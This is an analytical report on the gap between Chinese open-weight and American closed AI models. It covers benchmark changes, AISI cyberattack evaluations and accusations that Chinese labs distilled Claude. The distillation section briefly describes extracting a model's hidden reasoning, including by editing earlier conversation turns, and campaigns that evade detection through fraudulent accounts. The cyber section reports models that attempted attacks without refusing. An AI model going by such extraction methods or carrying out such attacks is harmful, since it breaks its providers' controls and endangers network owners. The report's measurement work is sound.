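Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. At launch it trailed the leader of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by three points. On 27 October Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index, which relies mainly on questions or answers that developers can't see, and K3.1 Pro fell 12 points behind. The simplest explanation is that Chinese laboratories had trained their models for the old, public tests. But the new tests are also harder and cover different work, so the wider gap alone doesn't show how much such training had helped.

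### The model

K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the model's progress to much more computation in the later stages of training, mainly reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains". Moonshot aimed the model at long tasks in coding, 3D design and financial research. In one internal test, K3.1 Pro worked on the software that controls a simulated human body. At first the body collapsed within seconds, but after 167 rounds of work it could walk for 11.2 seconds.

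The model's output costs $10 per million tokens, a third less than Moonshot charged for K3 at launch, according to TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot says it cut hacking-related data from the training.

Moonshot's most striking claim was that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of command-line work. That was ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%). When Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark itself, K3.1 Pro scored 67% and came first, so Moonshot had not exaggerated its score.

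On 26 October, the day before version 5 of the index came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was fourth on the old version with 55 points (박, 2026). *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, an article in a Korean technology newspaper, concluded that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap.

### Version 5 of the index

Artificial Analysis had already begun to rely more on private tests. Until the end of August 2026, tests with private questions or withheld answers made up about 20% of the index. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) raised that share to 40%, with the stated aim of making the index harder to game. Version 5 raised the share to 60%, added two benchmarks, replaced three with revised versions and dropped three others.

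The leader scored 58 before and after the change to private tests, while K3.1 Pro fell from 55 to 46. The best models with public weights at the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, four points below Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model.

Four of the nine benchmarks account for nearly all of the 12-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro. In this table, a benchmark's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two models' scores.

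| Benchmark | Private | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 points or more |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

K3.1 Pro's exact FrontierCode score is missing, but it is at most 28%, the best result of any open-weight model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, K3.1 Pro scored 29 points below the leader, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 63%.

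The entries in the "Private" column are deduced from the weights. Private tests make up 60% of the index, and 55% comes from AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience, CritPt and FrontierCode, which all have private questions or withheld answers. The other 5% must come from one of the two smallest benchmarks, because Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench 4.0 each have a weight of at least 10%. The two widest gaps in the table are therefore on tests outside the private 60%, and these gaps account for about seven of the 12 points.

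### Training towards public tests

A developer can train towards a public test without meaning to. People post benchmark questions and answers on the web, and the developer's software collects them with the rest of the training data, which researchers call contamination. A developer can also train towards a test deliberately, by adjusting the training until the score on a known benchmark rises, or by writing or buying practice tasks that resemble the benchmark. Keeping a test private prevents memorization and makes repeated adjustment harder, but it does little against practice tasks, because a developer who knows roughly what the test covers can still prepare for it.

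In April 2026 Lambert described a market in such tasks. Leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new training environments, which are simulated workplaces where an agent attempts tasks and a program marks the results. Laboratories close behind them, often Chinese, buy the environments later at a steep discount. Lambert expected the Chinese laboratories to keep up on any test in the Artificial Analysis index that an environment could mirror.

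This fits K3.1 Pro's results on the two command-line tests. It came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers familiar coding work, but got barely half the leader's score on Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific research and was new to the index. The model's developers probably had plenty of practice material for coding and much less for scientific research.

Sridhar Ramaswamy, the head of the data company Snowflake, asked on X whether open models had really been catching up or whether the old tests had leaked, as VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) reports.

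A leak explains the results less well. If Moonshot had trained K3.1 Pro on leaked answers, the model should have gained most on HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up selection from the well-known public benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. But K3.1 Pro scored little more than half as much as Claude on that test.

The earlier increase in private tests also seems to have made little difference to the gap. In July, when private tests made up about 20% of the index, Kimi K3 was three points behind the leader. In October, after that share had doubled, K3.1 Pro was also three points behind. The evidence is weak because both the Chinese model and the leader had changed, and K3.1 Pro may have improved enough to offset a disadvantage on private tests.

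### Harder questions and stricter marking

Version 5 would probably have widened the gap even if every question had been public, partly because of how some of the new tests are scored. On Terminal-Bench-Science, an agent gets credit for a task only if its work passes every check, and on FrontierCode, failing any essential check means a score of zero. Suppose each task has ten independent checks. An agent that passes 97% of checks will complete about 74% of the tasks (0.97¹⁰), while one that passes 90% will complete about 35% (0.90¹⁰), so a seven-point gap in checks passed becomes a 39-point gap in tasks completed.

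Removing easy questions has a similar effect. The index uses only 40 of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2, because Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, Opus 5.5 leads K3.1 Pro by 16 points. If both models can solve the 30 easier problems, their scores on the full set would be about 78% and 69%, which would reduce the lead to nine points without any change in either model's ability.

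The mix of subjects also changed. For example, Artificial Analysis dropped AA-LCR, the long-document test on which Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 in Moonshot's July comparison.

Comparing a single model's scores at different effort settings gives a rough idea of how much the scale has stretched. Users choose the setting, which mostly controls how long the model reasons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 20 points more at its highest setting than at its lowest on the previous version of the index, and 29 points more on version 5. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the difference grew from 10 points to 20.

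If K3.1 Pro's three-point gap had grown in the same proportion, it would now be between four and six points. The stretching would then explain one to three of the nine extra points, and the other six to eight would come from training towards the old tests and weakness at the new tasks. Even this estimate is uncertain, because a model that has memorized an answer doesn't need to reason for long, so removing memorized questions would also increase the difference between low and high effort.

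Artificial Analysis changed the secrecy, subjects, difficulty and marking of its tests on the same day, so it's impossible to tell how much each change contributed to the jump from three points to 12. Isolating the effect of secrecy would require comparing public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty. Artificial Analysis has now made that possible for one benchmark, AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall. It published some of the questions, chosen so that models score about the same on them as on the private ones. If a later model does clearly better on the public questions, its developer has probably trained on them.

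### The lag on 17 benchmarks

A study posted on the forum LessWrong around May 2026 gives broader evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests. It measured their lag on eight private benchmarks and nine public ones, mostly using data collected by Epoch AI. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

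The analysis uses a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model doing so, and it is plotted at the open-weight model's release date. If the same two models were first at several thresholds on one benchmark, the pair counts only once. This left about 110 lags, which were used to draw two smoothed trend lines, one for private tests and one for public tests.

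Few benchmarks have results for every important model, and a missing model can make a lag look longer or shorter than it was. The authors therefore rejected a threshold if including an untested model would probably have changed the result a lot. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make these judgements and overruled it where they thought it was too strict.

The study has the same basic weakness as the comparison between versions of the Artificial Analysis index, because its private and public benchmarks test different things. The private ones include abstract puzzles, research mathematics and long software tasks, while many of the public ones are school mathematics or multiple-choice exams. Reasoning had the longest lag of any subject, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private. Open-weight models may simply be worse at unfamiliar puzzles.

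Private tests can also give open-weight models scores that are too low. People who run these tests don't want to send their questions to the model's developer, so they usually rent the model from another company that promises not to store any data, and that company may have set it up badly. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* names faults at such providers as the biggest source of errors in evaluations, especially for new models. These errors would lengthen the apparent lag on private tests even if nobody had trained for the public ones.

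Some of the private tests weren't fully private either. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and companies whose closed models took the ARC-AGI tests could in principle have seen the questions on their servers. Both problems favour closed models, which makes the lag look longer.

A single additional result could also shift the estimate. Kimi K2.5 produced a lag of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, partly because few open-weight models had official scores. CAISI had measured 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the study excluded this score because CAISI had tested the model under different conditions. In the discussion below the study, one of its authors agreed that an official score at that level would have added lags of about five months at the highest thresholds and eight or nine months at some lower ones.

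Most of these problems inflate the lag measured on private tests, so the true effect of secrecy is probably smaller than the four-month difference between the two estimates. The effect is unlikely to be zero, though, because V4 Pro also had a longer lag on CAISI's less familiar tests than on better-known benchmarks. The authors speculate that the lag is even longer in real work than on private tests, because the makers of closed models have more business customers to learn from.

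### Did the old index overrate open-weight models?

Lambert thinks it did, according to VnExpress, which cites Business Insider. His opinion carries some weight because he builds open models and has reason to want them to look good, but he doesn't attribute their earlier scores to tuning alone. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, the day after version 5 came out, that raising a score is expensive but well understood, whereas designing a meaningful test for the best models is much harder.

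An index can overrate a group of models, even without a leak, if it happens to favour what they do best. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, found signs of this in June. He found that open-weight models' lag on the Artificial Analysis index was shrinking so steadily that a straight line reached zero on 3 December 2026. When he repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks run by the same company, however, the models' average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. He noted that much of the models' overall improvement had been in coding.

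The best defense of the old index is that customers were paying for coding. Cloutier and colleagues argued in August that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualized revenue. If so, the old index accurately compared models on the work that mattered commercially at the time, and version 5 measures newer skills that fewer customers need.

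K3.1 Pro's first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 supports this reply, but FrontierCode counts against it. FrontierCode also tests ordinary software work, using 132 tasks from real projects, and measures whether the project's maintainer would accept the result. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 46% of the tasks, and no open-weight model succeeded on more than 28%. The Chinese models seem much closer to the leaders at getting a program to work than at writing code that a maintainer would accept.

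A 12-point gap doesn't necessarily mean a long delay, either. On the company's separate Progress Index, K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was only about two months old when K3.1 Pro's weights were released. Opus 5.5 scored its 58 points at its most expensive setting, which costs $10.04 per task. At its lowest setting, it costs $0.98 and scores 35, well below K3.1 Pro. But cost doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27.

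By 8 December, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on version 5 had grown from 12 points to 18, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Unlike the jump in October, this increase came from new models rather than a change of tests. Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top score by seven points, while MiniMax M4, the new Chinese leader, was only one point ahead of K3.1 Pro.

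## Tests of cyberattack ability, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. In December it reported that the lag had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro attacked simulated company networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. The lag gives governments a period of warning in which defenders know that AI can carry out a certain kind of attack, but nobody can yet download a model that does it.

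### Why governments measure hacking separately

Nobody can recall published weights, and users can often remove a model's safeguards. Publishing a model that is good at hacking therefore creates a lasting risk of misuse, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Once a closed model reaches a new level of hacking skill, defenders can use it to find and fix weaknesses before an open-weight model catches up. For example, Epoch AI notes that Anthropic started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026.

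GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and no catastrophe followed its launch. Some sceptics cite this as evidence that the danger is exaggerated, but GPT-5.5 is a closed model with safeguards, so its launch is poor evidence about what happens when anyone can download a similar model.

General indices can't measure this warning time, and AISI cautions that its own results don't carry over to other abilities.

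### AISI's July study

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in two ways. The first was a set of 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill, with five attempts per task. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest suit a specialist with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

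The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI counted how many steps of a 32-step attack each model completed without help. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in hacking.

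The range of four to seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. V4 Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks and at least seven months behind on the network.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks. A model may also get stuck on a network because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill. Clark suspects the lag is longer on networks because of a general weakness in open-weight models, which can appear strong but generalize less well. The network test better measures what a model can do alone, while the narrow tasks are more useful for judging how much it could help a skilled person.

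AISI's earlier, internal tests covered open-weight models released from January to September 2025 and gave a lag of six to ten months. AISI chose the 70 tasks to compare results over time, which makes this series more consistent than CAISI's two general evaluations of 2026. The evidence that the lag shrank is fairly weak, because the two ranges overlap and only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level, so a single task changes the expert-level score by 12.5 percentage points. However, AISI matched the open-weight models to the same closed models when it used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed more tokens.

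The true lag may be slightly shorter than AISI's figures, because the testers made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance. Someone with the weights can spend as long as they like improving a model, including by training it further.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. V4 Pro cost $0.28, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

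### Kimi K3 and the limits of one benchmark

On 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and before it published the weights, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) released a joint preliminary assessment of the model's hacking ability. K3 was the best open-weight model they had tested but well below the best American models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the exact scores on ExploitBench, the main benchmark.

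| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32.2% | 76.2% (average) |
| ExploitBench, tasks with the most serious outcome | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 (average) |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| The Last Ones, complete runs | – | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

ExploitBench, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most serious outcome is running the attacker's code on the target.

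The joint assessment also gives each model an overall cyber rating. K3's rating comes from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' ratings draw on more tasks from more areas, so K3's has a wider margin of error.

With 41 tasks, a score of 32% would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way if each task were simply passed or failed. ExploitBench evidently gives partial credit, so the real margin is different and probably smaller. The 44-point gap to the American models is far too large to be chance. On ExploitBench alone, K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 could be chance, but K3 also got six steps further on the simulated network.

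The table shows that K3 never achieved the most serious outcome in 41 tries. A model with a 7% chance of doing so on each task would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so K3's true rate on flaws like these is probably below 7%.

All 41 flaws are in one piece of software, so even a precise score would not show whether K3 is poor at hacking in general or mainly at exploiting browsers. The Decoder suggests that K3 may have done poorly because it was trained on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation.

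*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security company Irregular, provides some independent evidence from three sets of tasks. K3 did well on short technical problems. It was also the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve a task in CyScenarioBench, which simulates attacks with many stages. It solved none of the tasks in the hardest set, which involved open-ended research on real software. K3 therefore seems weakest at finding and exploiting flaws in real programs, and somewhat better at moving through a simulated network.

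Irregular's results also imply a lag of roughly four to seven months. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and K3's weights came out in late July.

On The Last Ones, the lag looks even shorter if one complete run is enough. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that no model had finished the test before Mythos Preview, which finished 3 of 10 runs, and that GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10. Moonshot launched K3 exactly 100 days after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. But counting only the first success favors the follower. By July the best closed models were finishing most of their runs, while K3 got only about halfway on average.

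For ordinary customers, the gap in usable cyberattack ability is smaller than the table shows. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do, but ordinary customers use those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a modest effect. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model still did better than K3, scoring 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

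Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a weak limit because the absolute frontier includes closed models. A new open-weight model can be well behind the best closed ones and still be the most capable hacking tool anyone can download.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, shows that this is roughly what happened. AISI had built three new simulated networks with better security than The Last Ones. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) gives the detailed results.

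| Network | Security | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Small company network that follows basic security guidance, including antivirus on every machine | 3 of 10 runs complete; average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 runs complete; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Patched machines and restricted accounts; the model starts outside the network | 1 of 10 runs complete | No complete runs; step 21 of 23 at best |
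| Zero Energy | No planted weaknesses, and no known way in after a security review | 0 of 12 runs complete | 0 of 12 runs complete |

AISI again switched off the American model's safeguards and tested the Chinese model, K3.1 Pro, as released. K3.1 Pro did not refuse any requests, and each of its successful runs cost about $42.

With so few runs, K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 could still differ substantially in either direction. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The similar average steps on the first network are better evidence of parity than the single extra success. AISI did not test exploit development, K3's clearest weakness in July, this time, so K3.1 Pro could match Mythos 5 on networks and still trail it in exploit development.

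The networks were also easier to attack than real ones in some respects, because no defenders responded and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. An attacker with a 30% success rate who can keep trying unnoticed would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 83% of the time. The risk is lower if the first failed attempt alerts the victim.

### Four and a half months or seven

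Faisal puts the lag between Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro at about four and a half months, counting to the day Moonshot opened its service. The lag is nearly five months when counted to the day the weights were released, which is the date that matters for warning time.

The lag could be longer still, because Mythos 5 may not have been the first closed model at this level. Epoch AI describes it as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks, and ten runs per network are probably too few to detect a modest difference. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on the new networks, the lag should be measured from 7 April, which makes it just under seven months. That would agree with Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months for cyberattack skills.

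Five to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag in attacks on simulated networks. This is within or very close to AISI's range from July, although closed models had made a large jump in between. AISI warned in July that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but K3.1 Pro has now done so on simulated networks.

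### What the next warning covers

By the time K3.1 Pro's weights came out, the best closed models had improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run on the network where K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had failed. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. Even so, both models were a very large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available in July and had never succeeded on this network.

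AISI expects open-weight models to reach this level of ability during 2027. GPT-6 Astra was available when Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, so if open-weight models trail by five to seven months again, they would match it in the first half of the year. The lag could be longer this time if Moonshot filters its training data more strictly or the Chinese government intervenes. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. The final wording will determine whether the rules apply to general models with published weights.

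The weights for K3.1 Pro had been available to download for 34 days when AISI published its test results. Defenders can't wait for tests of open-weight models. The useful warning came earlier, when closed models first demonstrated what cyberattacks AI could carry out.

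## Distillation from American models: the accusations and what they explain

Anthropic has accused seven Chinese laboratories of secretly using Claude to improve their own models, and American officials have made similar accusations. The method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger one. If the Chinese laboratories depend on it, American companies could increase the lag by cutting off access to their models, which they began trying to do in 2026. There is good evidence, most of it from Anthropic, that several laboratories used Claude on a very large scale, but nobody has measured how much this improved their models.

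### Probabilities, answers and verdicts

Before it writes a token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the strict form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a student model learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. At each position in a text, training reduces this loss, summed over the whole vocabulary:

loss = −Σ p_teacher(token) × ln p_student(token)

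Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 50%, 45% and 5%. The loss is 0.75. It reaches its minimum, 0.38, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

A student can also learn from the teacher's written answers. These show only the token the teacher chose, so the loss is −ln p_student(chosen token), or 0.69 if the teacher wrote "Canberra". Training usually counts only the answer's tokens, not the question's, as in the experiments in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026). A single answer contains less information than the probabilities, because it doesn't show that Sydney was the teacher's second most likely answer. But over many sampled answers, the average of this loss equals the strict one, so a distiller can partly make up for the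 missing probabilities by collecting more answers.

Finally, the teacher can mark the student's own answers against a list of criteria, and the marks become rewards in reinforcement learning. This extends the method behind R1's reasoning to tasks that no simple program can mark, such as writing a report.

### What a paid service reveals

Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that strict distillation is impossible through a paid service because the service doesn't reveal the necessary probabilities. Any customer can still get written answers and verdicts.

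A model's reasoning is more valuable to a distiller than its answer, and American companies now hide it. Google at first showed Gemini's reasoning but soon stopped, which Lambert attributes to fear of distillation. Claude's service for programmers returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. The customer's software sends these blocks back with the next request so that Claude can continue its work.

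Distillers have several ways to recover or approximate a model's hidden reasoning. They can ask a model to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. They could also get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation. Some services provide a short summary of the reasoning, which another model can expand into an approximation of the original.

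### The accusations

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI made the first prominent accusation, that DeepSeek had extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI told members of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, according to the website dearhueman, which cites CNN.

On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The requests focused on coding, tool use and agentic tasks.

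In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had run a larger campaign (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between different ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*.

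On 8 September, three US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. They said Chinese firms had been targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Anthropic published new counts the same month, which appear in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

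| Anthropic's report | Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | – | – |
| | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | – | – |
| | MiniMax | Over 13 million | – | – |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
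| | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| | Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so its counts can't be added together. In February, Lambert reasonably dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as too few to matter, but the July count is about 80 times as high and covers only two weeks.

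Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would put Alibaba's 151 million exchanges at 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, used a fine-tuning dataset of 20 billion tokens. But much of Alibaba's traffic may never have become training text, since developers often use a strong model just to clean up data they already have.

### Replies and public evidence

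China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Beijing has also called threats of sanctions "technological bullying", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment. DeepSeek said it had collected the OpenAI answers in V3's training text by ordinary web crawling, but that does not address the later accusation that it ran accounts on Claude.

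Anthropic describes its evidence in some detail. It says it linked accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and watched MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Ordinary customers would be unlikely to produce these patterns.

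Outsiders can't check the counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, treats them as the provider's allegations. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. Resellers also mix distillation requests with those of other customers, so the counts may include innocent traffic. They may also miss undetected campaigns.

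The public evidence for Kratsios' accusation is weaker, because he didn't explain how the government knew. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot launched K3. That was probably too late to affect K3's pre-training, but Fable's outputs could still have helped in the last stages. This is more believable because Anthropic in September attributed 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also mentions one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model. Moonshot probably used Claude heavily while finishing K3, but how much of that use involved Fable, and what K3 gained from it, is unknown.

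The dispute is more about permission than technique. Anthropic and Kratsios both accept distillation as a legitimate way to make smaller models, and American laboratories routinely distil their own models. Critics reply that American companies trained their models on other people's writing, mostly without consent or payment.

### How much a student model gains

Controlled experiments show large gains from distillation for small models. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on worked solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3%. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the model scored 12% to 16% after training on worked solutions and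 11% after training on questions and final answers alone.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) has similar results for three students.

| Student | GSM8K, full reasoning | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, full reasoning | MATH, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 5.2% | 15.4% | 6.8% |
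| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 6.1% | 44.2% | 10.4% |

The table shows why distillers want the reasoning so badly and how much the result depends on the student model. Qwen has half as many parameters as the larger Llama model but scored nearly three times as high on MATH, presumably because its pre-training had prepared it better. A laboratory with a poor base model would gain much less from the same stolen reasoning.

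Anthropic ran a more relevant experiment, with a frontier model as the teacher and real software repairs as the test. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. That 8.6-point difference is slightly larger than the seven-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 in CAISI's tests. The comparison doesn't show how the student would have scored without any training on Claude's output.

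Later training can also remove much of the difference. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers expanded the summaries from closed models into approximate reasoning and trained student models on it. After reinforcement learning, these models did about as well as those trained on the full reasoning. The researchers could only test small models, so the result may not hold for one the size of Kimi K3.

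### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

The timing fits a large role for distillation. The Chinese laboratories began to gain ground on the Artificial Analysis index around autumn 2025, when agents were becoming more important. Lambert thinks distilling Claude is much more useful for agents than it was for earlier kinds of work. The Chinese models have also come closest to the leaders in coding and agent work, the areas the reported campaigns targeted.

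But on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap between the two countries grew from about three points in January 2025 to about nine in November, according to SCSP's estimates from Epoch AI's chart. The US agencies say distillation was under way throughout that period. The faster Chinese progress on the Artificial Analysis index might also come from the practice tasks that laboratories buy, which cover much the same skills as the index tests.

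Kimi K3's weak hacking scores are another possible sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. This is plausible, but K3 also did badly on very hard mathematics, which those filters don't explain. Anthropic also says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that Z.ai managed to distil the hacking abilities of leading American models. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was worse at hacking than K3.

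Much of what the Chinese labs have achieved can't have come from Claude's answers. Those answers don't reveal the network's design, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have published their own methods for saving memory and spreading work across a model's "experts", its specialized sub-networks. In reinforcement learning, a model also has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing power. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that K3's success owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources.

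Anastasios Angelopoulos, who heads Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models improve simply by learning from American ones. But K3's first place in Arena's web development ranking is weak evidence for his view, because a model trained on another model's outputs can outperform it on a narrow task.

Following is also easier than leading, even without copying, because a lab that knows a method works can stop spending time on the alternatives. Google, for example, quickly followed OpenAI with its own reasoning model.

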